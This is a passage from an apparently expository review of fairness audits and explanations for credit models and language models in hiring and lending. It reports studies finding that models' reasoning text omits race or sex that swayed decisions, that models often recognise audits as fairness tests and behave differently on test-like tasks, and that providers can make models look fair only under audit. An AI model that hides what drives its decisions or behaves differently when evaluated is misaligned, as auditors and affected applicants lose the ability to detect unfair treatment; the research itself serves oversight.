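The largest of these lending examples is in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026), which used 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. About 15 per cent of the loans defaulted within twelve months. The readable model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It left out sensitive attributes, but its disparate-impact ratio (the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's) was 0.67. US anti-discrimination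 law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, according to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023). The model also fell short on equal opportunity, because its approval rate among people who would repay was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group.

A neural network was more accurate than the logistic regression, but its outcomes were less equal across groups. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer, was 0.792 against 0.734 for the logistic regression, while its disparate-impact ratio was only 0.58. Alcarva then tried several corrections. Reweighing, which changes how much each past case counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model if a second model can guess the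 applicant's group from its output, gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765.

One lender's data can't show that readable models generally produce more equal outcomes than neural networks, or that correction always involves so small a trade-off. But the logistic regression is a useful test of what reading a model can establish. A reader could have checked every weight and found no sensitive attribute without learning that the ratio was 0.67. Calculating that ratio required the model's decisions and a record of which group each person belonged to.

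### Looking for proxies

If the protected attribute isn't an input to the model, an auditor can check whether the other inputs reveal it. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) trained separate models to predict an applicant's gender from the remaining demographic and financial inputs. If those inputs carried no information about gender, the predictions would be about as accurate as random guessing.

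For the lender with one rule, if the groups are the same size, the best way to guess applicants' groups from their credit histories is to assign those with short histories to group B and everyone else to group A. This is right for 80 of 100 people in group B and 60 of 100 in group A, or 70 per cent overall, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Credit history is therefore linked to group, but the guesses would be just as accurate if the lender recorded credit histories and never used them. To show that the model uses a proxy, an auditor needs data showing this link and evidence that the model relies on credit history, which a faithful explanation can provide.

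Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether the lender is justified in using it. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, try to build this question into the explanation. They start from abductive explanations, which are sets of features that are enough to fix a decision. They then add background knowledge about "aptitude", a property that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership, and a mapping that matches people of equal aptitude across groups. The method can then pick out features that act as unjustified proxies, which they illustrate on German credit data. The mapping is the hardest part, because someone has to decide, for instance, whether a three-year credit history in one group indicates the same reliability as a six-year history in another. People who disagree about that will reach different conclusions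 about the same model.

An audit can also miss a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as a postcode, when the proxy is correlated with another input. Postcode and income may carry much the same information, and a trained model may rely mainly on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated features have similar true importance, an audit of a single trained model has about a one in two chance of flagging the proxy. Retraining from a different random starting point could move the postcode from third to eighth in the importance ranking. The paper recommends training several models and combining their attributions.

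Two models trained from different starting points may rely on different features, and SHAP may describe each model correctly. This result is therefore a stronger reason to doubt claims about how the lender trains its models, or about next year's version, than to doubt a finding about the model now in use. The two groups' approval rates also don't depend on which correlated input an auditor ranks higher.

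### What researchers have claimed for explanations

Many people believe that explanations make models fairer. Deck and colleagues collected 175 articles and found seven recurring claims: that explanations help achieve fairness in a general sense, make models seem fairer, and help people report on fairness, trace the sources of unfairness, reduce it, judge how fair a model is, and put their own ideas of fairness into practice. One article they quote describes explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". They conclude that the claims are often vague, rest on unstated moral assumptions or don't match what the methods can do.

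The list mixes different benefits. Tracing the source of an unfair result is a technical task, while improving people's perception of fairness is a benefit only if the model is fair. Popoola and Sheppard describe research in which students rated simplified decision-tree explanations as fairer than complex ones, although the underlying decisions were equally biased. The strong claims still appear despite the criticism. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, lists fairness as a benefit on the grounds that explanations can uncover bias and so help "ensure" fair decisions for everyone.

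Two experiments give a better idea of when explanations help. Goyal and colleagues asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The applications were real, but the researchers added an invented gender or university, and some of the universities were women's colleges. They then trained a model to be biased against women, either directly or through the university. In each round of ten applications, the model predicted timely repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

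Explanations made participants more likely to notice that the model was unfair when it used gender directly, but made no significant difference to how fair they thought it was when it used the university. Noticing the bias evidently wasn't enough to make people correct for it, since in both versions, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, and the gap between men and women grew.

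The researchers then told participants about the model's unequal approval rates, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. In the university version, disclosures combined with explanations made people more aware of the unfairness and led them to accept more women. Without explanations, disclosing both facts raised awareness but didn't significantly change the balance of decisions. This fits the proxy example, since participants needed the disclosure to learn how the university related to gender and the explanation to see how it affected each prediction. The participants were recruited online and weren't loan officers, and the bias was artificial, so the size of these effects in a bank is unknown.

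In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a different task, hate speech detection. They replaced words that identify a group, such as "black" or "Muslim", with words for another group and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. This is a matched-pair test, which compares a model's output on two cases that differ in only one attribute. They then checked whether 16 variants of explanation methods gave high attributions to the identity words in the cases where the prediction changed most.

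The better variants of the explanation methods could identify predictions that relied on identity words. One gradient method divided 4,000 predictions about comments that mentioned race into two halves, according to how much identity words seemed to matter. Swapping these words changed the predictions by an average of 5.02 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in the half where they seemed to matter most, and by 0.09 points in the other half. Penalising reliance on identity words during training also reduced several kinds of bias, often with little loss of accuracy.

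But the explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Running the word-swap test on a validation set was consistently better and often took less computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias change how attributions behave, so that scores from different models aren't comparable. Neither the explanations nor the fairness measured on the validation set did better than chance at predicting gaps in error rates between groups on new data.

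The success at finding biased predictions is also limited, because the identity words were visible in the text, as gender was in the direct version of the loan experiment, and the researchers had a list of them. Anyone with such a list can test for bias without an explanation, by swapping the words and rerunning the model. Explanations would be more valuable for finding a proxy that nobody had thought to list, but this experiment didn't test that.

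### Fair procedures

People might have grounds for complaint even when a model gives them equal outcomes. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants who are identical apart from their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. This unequal treatment is a matter of procedural fairness, which concerns how an institution reaches its decisions. The concept has roots in social psychology, where experiments found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they believe the process was fair.

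The psychological idea of fairness is broader than the version researchers usually test in models. Deck and colleagues cite six components: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and correctability. An explanation may help detect bias or inconsistency, but correctability requires a way to appeal, which no attribution method provides.

Mougan and colleagues propose a measurable version that they call equal treatment. It requires a person's SHAP values, taken together, to be statistically independent of group membership. SHAP values add up to the score minus a constant, so if their joint distribution is the same in both groups, the scores must have the same distribution too. Equal treatment therefore implies demographic parity. An auditor can test for equal treatment by training a classifier to guess people's group from their SHAP values and checking whether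 it beats chance.

This is a valid way to test a fairness criterion using explanations, but it requires group labels for a sample of people, and anyone who has those can compare the groups' scores directly. The classifier may also fail to beat chance because it is weak or has too little data. It is also debatable whether equal treatment is the right standard. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their salary and rental income. One group's income is mostly salaries and the other's is mostly rents, but the totals have the same distribution. The SHAP values would differ between the groups, so the test would indicate unequal treatment even though the lender applied the same formula to everyone.

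Popoola and Sheppard avoid this by comparing only people who are alike in relevant respects. They call an explanation method *E* fair, for a given model, if

$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b)$$

*A* is the protected attribute, and *X*_rel contains the task-relevant features, meaning all features except *A* and its proxies. Among people with the same task-relevant features, each kind of explanation should be equally common in every group.

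They argue that nobody can establish this from observational data without causal assumptions, because the condition compares the explanation a person would get as a member of one group with the one the same person would get as a member of another, and real data contain only one of the two. The formula, however, compares different people who share the same relevant features. An auditor could estimate both sides from ordinary data, given a list of relevant features, enough people from both groups for each combination of them, and access to the explanations.

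Assumptions enter earlier, when the auditor chooses which features are relevant. In the example of the lender that looks only at credit history, an auditor who treats history as relevant compares people with the same history, finds that they all get the same explanation whatever their group, and calls the explanations fair. An auditor who treats history as a proxy leaves it out of *X*_rel and compares the groups as a whole. This auditor finds that 40 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B get the explanation "short history", and calls the explanations unfair. The two auditors have the same data and reach different conclusions only because they make different causal or moral judgements about credit history.

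The causal argument does apply to a stronger requirement, that a person's explanation would have stayed the same if they had belonged to another group. As with counterfactual fairness, changing the group on a form and rerunning the model can't establish this.

Popoola and Sheppard's other argument, about a model that behaves fairly only on an auditor's queries, establishes an important limit on audits, which can't certify how a model treats applicants if the provider can make it behave differently during the audit. They regard the argument as setting a broader, permanent limit on explanation methods that use only inputs and outputs, but the proof needs the auditor's queries to differ from real applications in a way the model can detect. The trick in the proof doesn't work if the auditor instead explains the deployed model's decisions on a random sample of real files. In fact, if a fair model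 and an unfair one gave every person the same explanation, both would satisfy the definition or both would violate it, because the definition is only about explanations.

An explanation method can be unfair by being less accurate for some groups than for others, for instance because a linear approximation fits the model poorly where the training data included few similar people. An average faithfulness score for the whole population can hide this difference, so it helps to compute the score for each group separately.

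### What access does an auditor need?

A provider can deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. How far this undermines audits in general depends partly on a result that Popoola and Sheppard describe in two incompatible ways. In their introduction, they say it proves that no method in a certain broad class can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. Later they say it contains specific constructions but no universal impossibility theorem.

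In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that, for several gradient-type explanation methods, any classifier has a counterpart that gives the same outputs on the data but almost any explanation one likes. The proof assumes that real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. It does not rule out every explanation method, and the paper also proposes modified explanations that were considerably harder to manipulate in its experiments. The modification requires an estimate of where the real data lie, which took about 48 hours to produce on four graphics processors for one set of small colour photographs.

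In this result, the honest and the misleading model make the same decisions about real people. Their approval rates in each group are therefore the same, and an auditor can measure those rates correctly whatever the explanations look like. This is a good reason for an audit to examine decisions before explanations.

Deck and colleagues point out that people outside the company often have to rely on whatever information it selects for them. An auditor who wants to avoid this needs different access for different questions:

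| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do approval rates differ between groups? | Final decisions on real applicants, and their group membership |
| Do people who would repay have the same chance of approval? | The same, plus repayment, including for some people the lender would normally refuse |
| Does the model respond directly to the protected attribute? | The ability to run the deployed model on altered files |
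| Which proxies does it rely on? | The deployed model, real files and group membership |
| Would the finding survive retraining? | The training data and code |

The second row is the most expensive, because the lender would have to approve a random sample of applicants it expects to default, or find out whether they repaid loans from other lenders. The third and fourth rows are useful only if the model being tested is the one that makes the decisions. An auditor can check this by running past applications through the model and comparing the outputs with the lender's records. Holding a copy of the model also helps, as does mixing test files with real ones so that the provider can't tell which are tests.

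The table includes final decisions because staff may overrule the model. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. For example, a model with equal approval rates for groups A and B doesn't help group B much if loan officers mostly overrule it in favour of group A.

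### Finding where a gap comes from

Once an auditor has measured a gap between groups, explanations can help find what produces it, which a comparison of approval rates can't do. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) adapts Shapley values so that they add up to the gap. A simple version needs only ordinary SHAP values. The auditor averages each input's SHAP values within each group and subtracts one group's average from the other's. These differences add up to the gap in the model's average output.

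In the two-feature credit model, the lender refused 15 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other when short histories were more common in one group and high card use was equally common in both. With refusal as the output, credit history accounts for all of this 20-point gap and card use for none. Yet card use has a positive SHAP value for every person the lender refuses, so an auditor who read only individual explanations could easily have blamed both inputs for the gap.

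*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses a related decomposition and tests statistically whether a feature contributes differently to each group. On census data about income, they found that age and weekly working hours mostly counted against women, while marital status counted against men. They also explain why the sign of a feature's contribution within each group matters when deciding what to change. If income raises approval for both men and women but does more for men, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. But if a feature raises approval for men and lowers it for women, reducing its influence narrows the gap and helps women.

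A decomposition like this doesn't show whether the input is a legitimate reason for the difference. Working hours may contribute to a gap because some people work less to care for children, and the numbers are the same whether or not one thinks a lender should take that into account. The decomposition also doesn't predict what will happen if the lender removes the input. A retrained model may put more weight on postcode or length of employment, which may bring back part of the gap. The lender can find out by retraining the model without the input and measuring the approval rates again.

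## Do a language model's stated reasons and internal states reveal bias?

When an employer or lender gives a language model an application as plain text, an auditor has no fixed list of inputs whose contributions can be added up. The auditor can instead examine the reasoning the model writes before its answer and the internal states it computes. Either might show that the model has used an applicant's race or sex. To test whether they do, researchers need independent evidence that race or sex affected the answer, which they usually get from matched pairs, such as two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name.

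### Reasoning that leaves out race and sex

Earlier matched-pair studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed nearly all the difference between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept such instructions but made the task more like real hiring. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points then appeared. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11.

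Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's culture description was causing the gaps, but deleting it left them about as large.

Making the models reason first had an unpredictable effect. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they wrote out their reasoning, but returned when they were also told to select only the top 10 per cent of candidates. This last test used an older Claude model.

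Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning text for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found any justification that mentioned race or gender. They looked more closely at a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic signal reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never mentioned that signal.

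A recruiter who reads one of these rejections sees an ordinary reason, such as too little experience with a required tool. The reason may even be true of the résumé. But the text doesn't mention that the same experience was enough when the résumé had a different name on it, and nobody can discover that from one application.

### Searching for influences nobody listed

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search so that it could also turn up attributes nobody had thought of. Their procedure has five steps:

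1. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but none of the tested model's answers, and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each attribute. Another model throws out attributes whose edits would change something else as well, which eliminated 42 per cent of the candidates.
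2. The tested model decides on the unaltered applications. If its reasoning cites an attribute as a ground for the decision in more than 30 per cent of responses, the attribute drops out, because it is not an unmentioned influence.
3. For each remaining attribute, a language model rewrites applications into matched pairs, one version with the attribute and one without, and the tested model decides on both.
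4. The procedure checks the reasoning again, this time only for pairs that received opposite decisions. It drops the attribute if more than 30 per cent of these cite it.
5. A statistical test determines whether the reversals favour one version more often than chance would explain.

The test is McNemar's, which ignores pairs that received the same decision twice. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeds and *c* the number in which only the second does. In the form given by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the statistic is

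$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If the attribute makes no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, which gives a statistic of about 186.

Testing many attributes makes some false alarms likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5 per cent significance level among them, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 40 attributes, each would have to be significant at the 0.125 per cent level, which requires a test statistic above about 10.4. The procedure tests in stages and stops early when an effect is already clear or has almost no chance of becoming significant.

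The method was run on seven models: two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table lists the attributes that raised acceptance rates but were mentioned in the models' reasoning too rarely to pass the threshold.

| Task | Attribute that helped | Models affected | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name, pronoun or label | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
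| Hiring | Name or affiliation associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Better Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | More formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

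Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, whether or not the shift is unfair. A university might have good reason to care about an applicant's English, for example, but a lender would struggle to justify approving applicants more often because they write formally.

The models' reasoning text also mentioned many of the attributes that affected their decisions, including geographic proximity and international experience, so it does reveal some influences. But the study can't show what proportion of influences the text reveals, because the check in step 2 removes frequently cited attributes without testing whether they affect the decisions.

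### How much did the text omit?

Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when one added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one, with identical financial details. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. In cases where the decision was reversed, only 12.4 per cent of responses cited religion, which is below the 30 per cent threshold.

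Some of these decisions would have changed regardless of religion, because language models can give different answers to almost identical texts. The reasoning therefore did not necessarily conceal the influence of religion in the roughly seven in eight cases where it left religion out. The effect size, the 2,500 pairs and the reported significance level together imply roughly 350 reversals, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If chance reversals are equally common in both directions, they could account for about 260 of the 350, leaving about 90 due to religion. The text mentioned religion in 12.4 per cent of the 350 reversals, or about 43. Depending on how many of those mentions fell among the 90, the text omitted religion in anything from about half to all of the cases where it mattered. Even the lower figure is bad for anyone who relies on the text. Running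 the same application several times would help narrow this range.

The definition of a mention also creates the opposite problem, because the procedure counts a statement that religion is not a factor as a mention of religion. In baseline responses, Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related attribute 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning often described demographic details as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent of the seven models, and an auditor would learn from such text that the model had picked up on race. But a model whose reasoning dismisses race while its decisions still depend on it would pass the procedure's filter, even though its explanation would be more misleading than one that left race out.

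There is good evidence that the procedure can detect unstated biases. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain attributes, either openly or without saying so in its reasoning. The procedure caught 85 per cent of the unstated biases and correctly filtered out all the open ones. It also found a gender effect in all five repeated runs of the loan task on the smaller Gemma. Individual entries are less reliable than the overall pattern. Only 67 per cent of the detected effects had a 95 per cent confidence interval that excluded zero, which is odd because they had passed a stricter test. Some entries also overlap, since the procedure tests gender separately through names, pronouns and labels.

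*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking for reasons makes models fairer, using 18 models and résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, but models could still infer ethnicity almost perfectly, mostly from the languages. The models tended to favour markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so the preference for women and minorities in the American-style tests isn't universal. Asking for a two- or three-sentence rationale didn't consistently reduce the disparities, and sometimes increased them.

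### Removing a direction from the internal state

If the text can omit race, the model's internal state may still show it. Language models process text in layers, and after each layer the state at each token is a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks looked for a direction in this space that separates texts about Black and White people, and another for men and women. They averaged the states over examples of each group in a separate synthetic dataset, took the difference between the two averages and scaled it. Then they edited the state *v* at every layer and token:

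$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u\rangle - m\right)u$$

Here *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far the state lies along it, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 6 along the direction and the other averages 2, the edit moves every state to 4 along that direction without changing it in any other direction.

In four open models, this intervention reduced the gaps that remained after anti-bias instructions, typically to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the résumé signalled race only through the applicant's college, such as Morehouse, a historically Black college, even though the direction came from other kinds of examples.

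The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit that set the position along the direction to zero damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

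This is fairly strong evidence about what the models were doing, because the gap existed before the researchers edited the internal state and shrank when they removed the information along one direction. That direction may carry more than race. A college also signals prestige and region, and the edit might suppress some of that too. Even if it does, the matched pairs confirm that the repair worked.

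### Equal approvals, different internal states

Tripathy and Buckmann, researchers at the Bank of England, examined the opposite case, a model whose decisions already looked equal. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same credit score, income, loan and location, one with a name associated with Black people and one with a name associated with White people. Gemma 3 12B had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny. It approved 27.27 per cent of the White-named applications and 27.13 per cent of the Black-named ones. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one, and McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.83. (A result like this is still compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.7 percentage points.)

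Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the internal states at the last token before the answer. For each layer *l*, they averaged the difference over all *N* pairs:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

The length of this vector grew from about 0 at the start to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses just before answering. This interpretation needs some caution because the states themselves also get larger. The vector's length was about 1 per cent of a typical state's at both layer 24, where its growth began, and layer 46, where it peaked, so it grew roughly in proportion to the states between those layers. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference, which suggests that the vector does reflect race or something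 correlated with it.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they used activation steering on 100 pairs, adding up to 40 times the average difference to the model's internal state for a single application. At layers 18 to 24, the strongest push towards the Black average turned almost all of the 32 approved White-named applications into denials. Pushing approved Black-named applications towards the White average had little effect, and pushing denied applications in either direction rarely produced approvals.

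In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions on applications with Black-associated names were easier to reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention made the answers incoherent, so the result provided no evidence about race. All three models had approved the two groups at similar rates.

Finally, Tripathy and Buckmann looked for the parts of Gemma's state that carried the difference. They used sparse autoencoders at four layers to split the state into features, 16,000 per autoencoder, and ranked these by how strongly they varied with the race associated with the name. None of the top features had a recognisable racial meaning. The information may be spread across many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

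### What a strong push can show

Steering doesn't show that a state changes decisions in normal use, and here the matched pairs suggest that it mostly doesn't. The main concern is the size of the change that steering makes. If the natural difference is 1 per cent of the state at layer 24, a multiplier of 40 adds a change about 40 per cent as large as the state itself, which is more than any applicant's name would produce.

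A push of this size might move the network's state outside its usual range and change the output through components that are inactive on natural inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these components "hidden pathways". A reversal through such a pathway would be weak evidence of how the model treats real applicants.

The same concern affects an experiment in which Tripathy and Buckmann inserted the difference vector from layer 46 at layer 24. Multiplying it by 10 was enough to reverse every approval, which they take as evidence that the later signal matters for decisions. But the later vector is also much longer, so each multiple of it changes the model's activations more. Length also complicates their placebo test, in which vectors for differences between names from the same racial group reversed far fewer decisions but were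 also shorter. A control vector of the same length would make a fairer comparison.

Well-controlled experiments show that the direction of a steering vector can matter as well as its size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared this kind of steering with random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated outputs to the same extent. Steering in the intended direction changed behaviour, while the average effect of all three controls was close to zero. It is therefore quite possible that the mortgage result would hold under a better control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds another useful check by comparing the edited states of Gemma 3 with the ordinary variation between prompts and confirming that the edits stay within it.

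The asymmetry is even harder to interpret as a hidden prejudice. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) tested models including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B and found directions that correctly detect a concept but steer the model away from it when added. Moving a state towards the Black average may therefore not make the model treat the applicant as more likely to be Black. The distance from the decision threshold also matters, because a barely approved application is easier to reverse than a clearly rejected one.

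A better reason to take the internal difference seriously is that equal decisions under one prompt may not hold under another. Tripathy and Buckmann found that equal treatment could break down when someone deliberately altered the model's instructions or retrained a small part of it. Karvonen and Marks got a similar result without any hostile intent, just by adding a company description. An internal difference is therefore a reason to test other prompts. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) give a further reason to take it seriously in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*: in several open models, an applicant's or user's demographic attributes affected the internal representation of their expertise even where the outputs showed no disparity, and intervening on that representation changed answers in a hiring task.

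Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators require vendors to show that inserting such vectors doesn't systematically alter outcomes. This seems too strict as a pass mark. A model could fail because of a change to its internal state that no application would produce, even if it treats every real applicant equally. It would make more sense to use the result to choose which prompts to test with matched pairs.

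### Looking for race in individual neurons

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, had more success locating racial information with a method that searches for it directly. They trained a probe to recognise racial and ethnic groups from the internal states of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then looked for neurons whose contribution to the state pointed in the same direction as the probe, and kept those whose associated words fitted the group.

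They found many such neurons. Some corresponded to explicit labels such as "Asian", others to surnames, countries or colonial history, and others to offensive stereotypes. Direct mentions of race in clinical notes and indirect cues, such as a need for an interpreter, led to partly different sets of neurons.

Hu and colleagues also asked the models to infer a patient's race from indirect cues alone. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. During these predictions, the neurons linked to indirect Asian cues were more active than those linked to explicit Asian labels. Yet reversing the contribution of the explicit-label neurons corrected more of the errors, about 80 per cent in Llama. This suggests that a neuron's activity does not reliably indicate how much it influences the answer.

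The interventions were fairly strong, and at the highest setting, 63 per cent of Qwen's answers were unusable and Mistral's moved towards a different wrong group. The experiment also asked the models to name a patient's race, and a model can identify a surname as Chinese without treating the patient differently because of it.

The failed search with sparse autoencoders and this successful search for neurons are consistent. In both, racial information seems to be spread over many components, so an auditor who removes a handful of them can't claim to have removed race from the model. Karvonen and Marks's edit doesn't require finding all the components, because it acts on a direction through the whole internal state.

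Internal evidence can also help explain the source of a measured effect. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) studied 29 models, including ten pairs of the same model before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and human preferences. This training increased the advantage of female and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. In Olmo 3 32B, it also shifted the final layer's contribution to the hiring decision in favour of women and Black people and against disabled people. This shift matches a difference in decisions that the researchers had already measured, so its relevance doesn't depend on artificially changing the model's internal state.

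### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these studies are well behind the current frontier, and the effects change in size and even direction between generations. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 matched pairs on each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

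Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. However, when an audit showed one application under four different names, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time without prompting. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that models with safety training suppress stereotypes on tasks that look like bias tests but still show them on others, so Vohra and Ravikiran also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Only 2 per cent of unprompted answers then identified a fairness test, and there was still no significant effect.

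*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) reported no significant effects of gender, ethnicity or origin on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs. But the shortlists also changed when the researchers ran each model seven times on the same CVs. On average, a single run left out 30 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's usual top five candidates and 18 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Adding a demographic cue changed GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as rerunning the model did, and changed GPT-6.1 Sol's less than rerunning did. This variation between runs could easily hide a small bias. JEV, a model that returns probabilities without writing text, gave nearly identical results in each run, and for JEV the researchers could detect effects of less than 0.4 points on a 100-point scale.

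These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the problem has gone. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models gave higher scores to female-named candidates in a Japanese setting. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, the kind with which Karvonen and Marks' models had looked fair. All these audits of newer models measured decisions, so they don't show whether a current frontier model's reasoning text would mention race or sex if either influenced the decision.

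An employer who wants to use such a model would do best to run matched pairs in its own prompts, with its own job descriptions, and to repeat each pair enough times to measure the noise. The reasoning text can suggest what to vary. For example, Grok's text describes "Shanice" as probably from an underrepresented minority, which gives an auditor an attribute to test. Race is still worth testing when the text doesn't mention it. Internal methods can suggest prompts that might lead to unequal treatment, and sometimes a way to correct it, but they require access to the model's weights. For a closed model, only the developer and those it gives access can use them.

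Matched pairs of applications that differ only in a name can't detect a proxy such as a short credit history, because both applications contain the same history.

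## Can explanations reveal that a model will fail?

An auditor who runs matched pairs must choose in advance which attribute to vary, but explanations might expose faults that nobody was looking for. They have done so with photographs of horses and with hospital records, although in both cases someone had to combine the explanation with outside knowledge.

### A tag in the corner of the picture

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both had excellent accuracy on held-back pictures. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output, step by step, to give every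 pixel a share of it. On one picture, the neural network's map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a source tag.

About a fifth of the horse pictures in the PASCAL challenge had a copyright watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried one. Neither the organisers nor the participants noticed the watermarks for years. Accuracy scores couldn't reveal the problem, because the test pictures came from the same collection.

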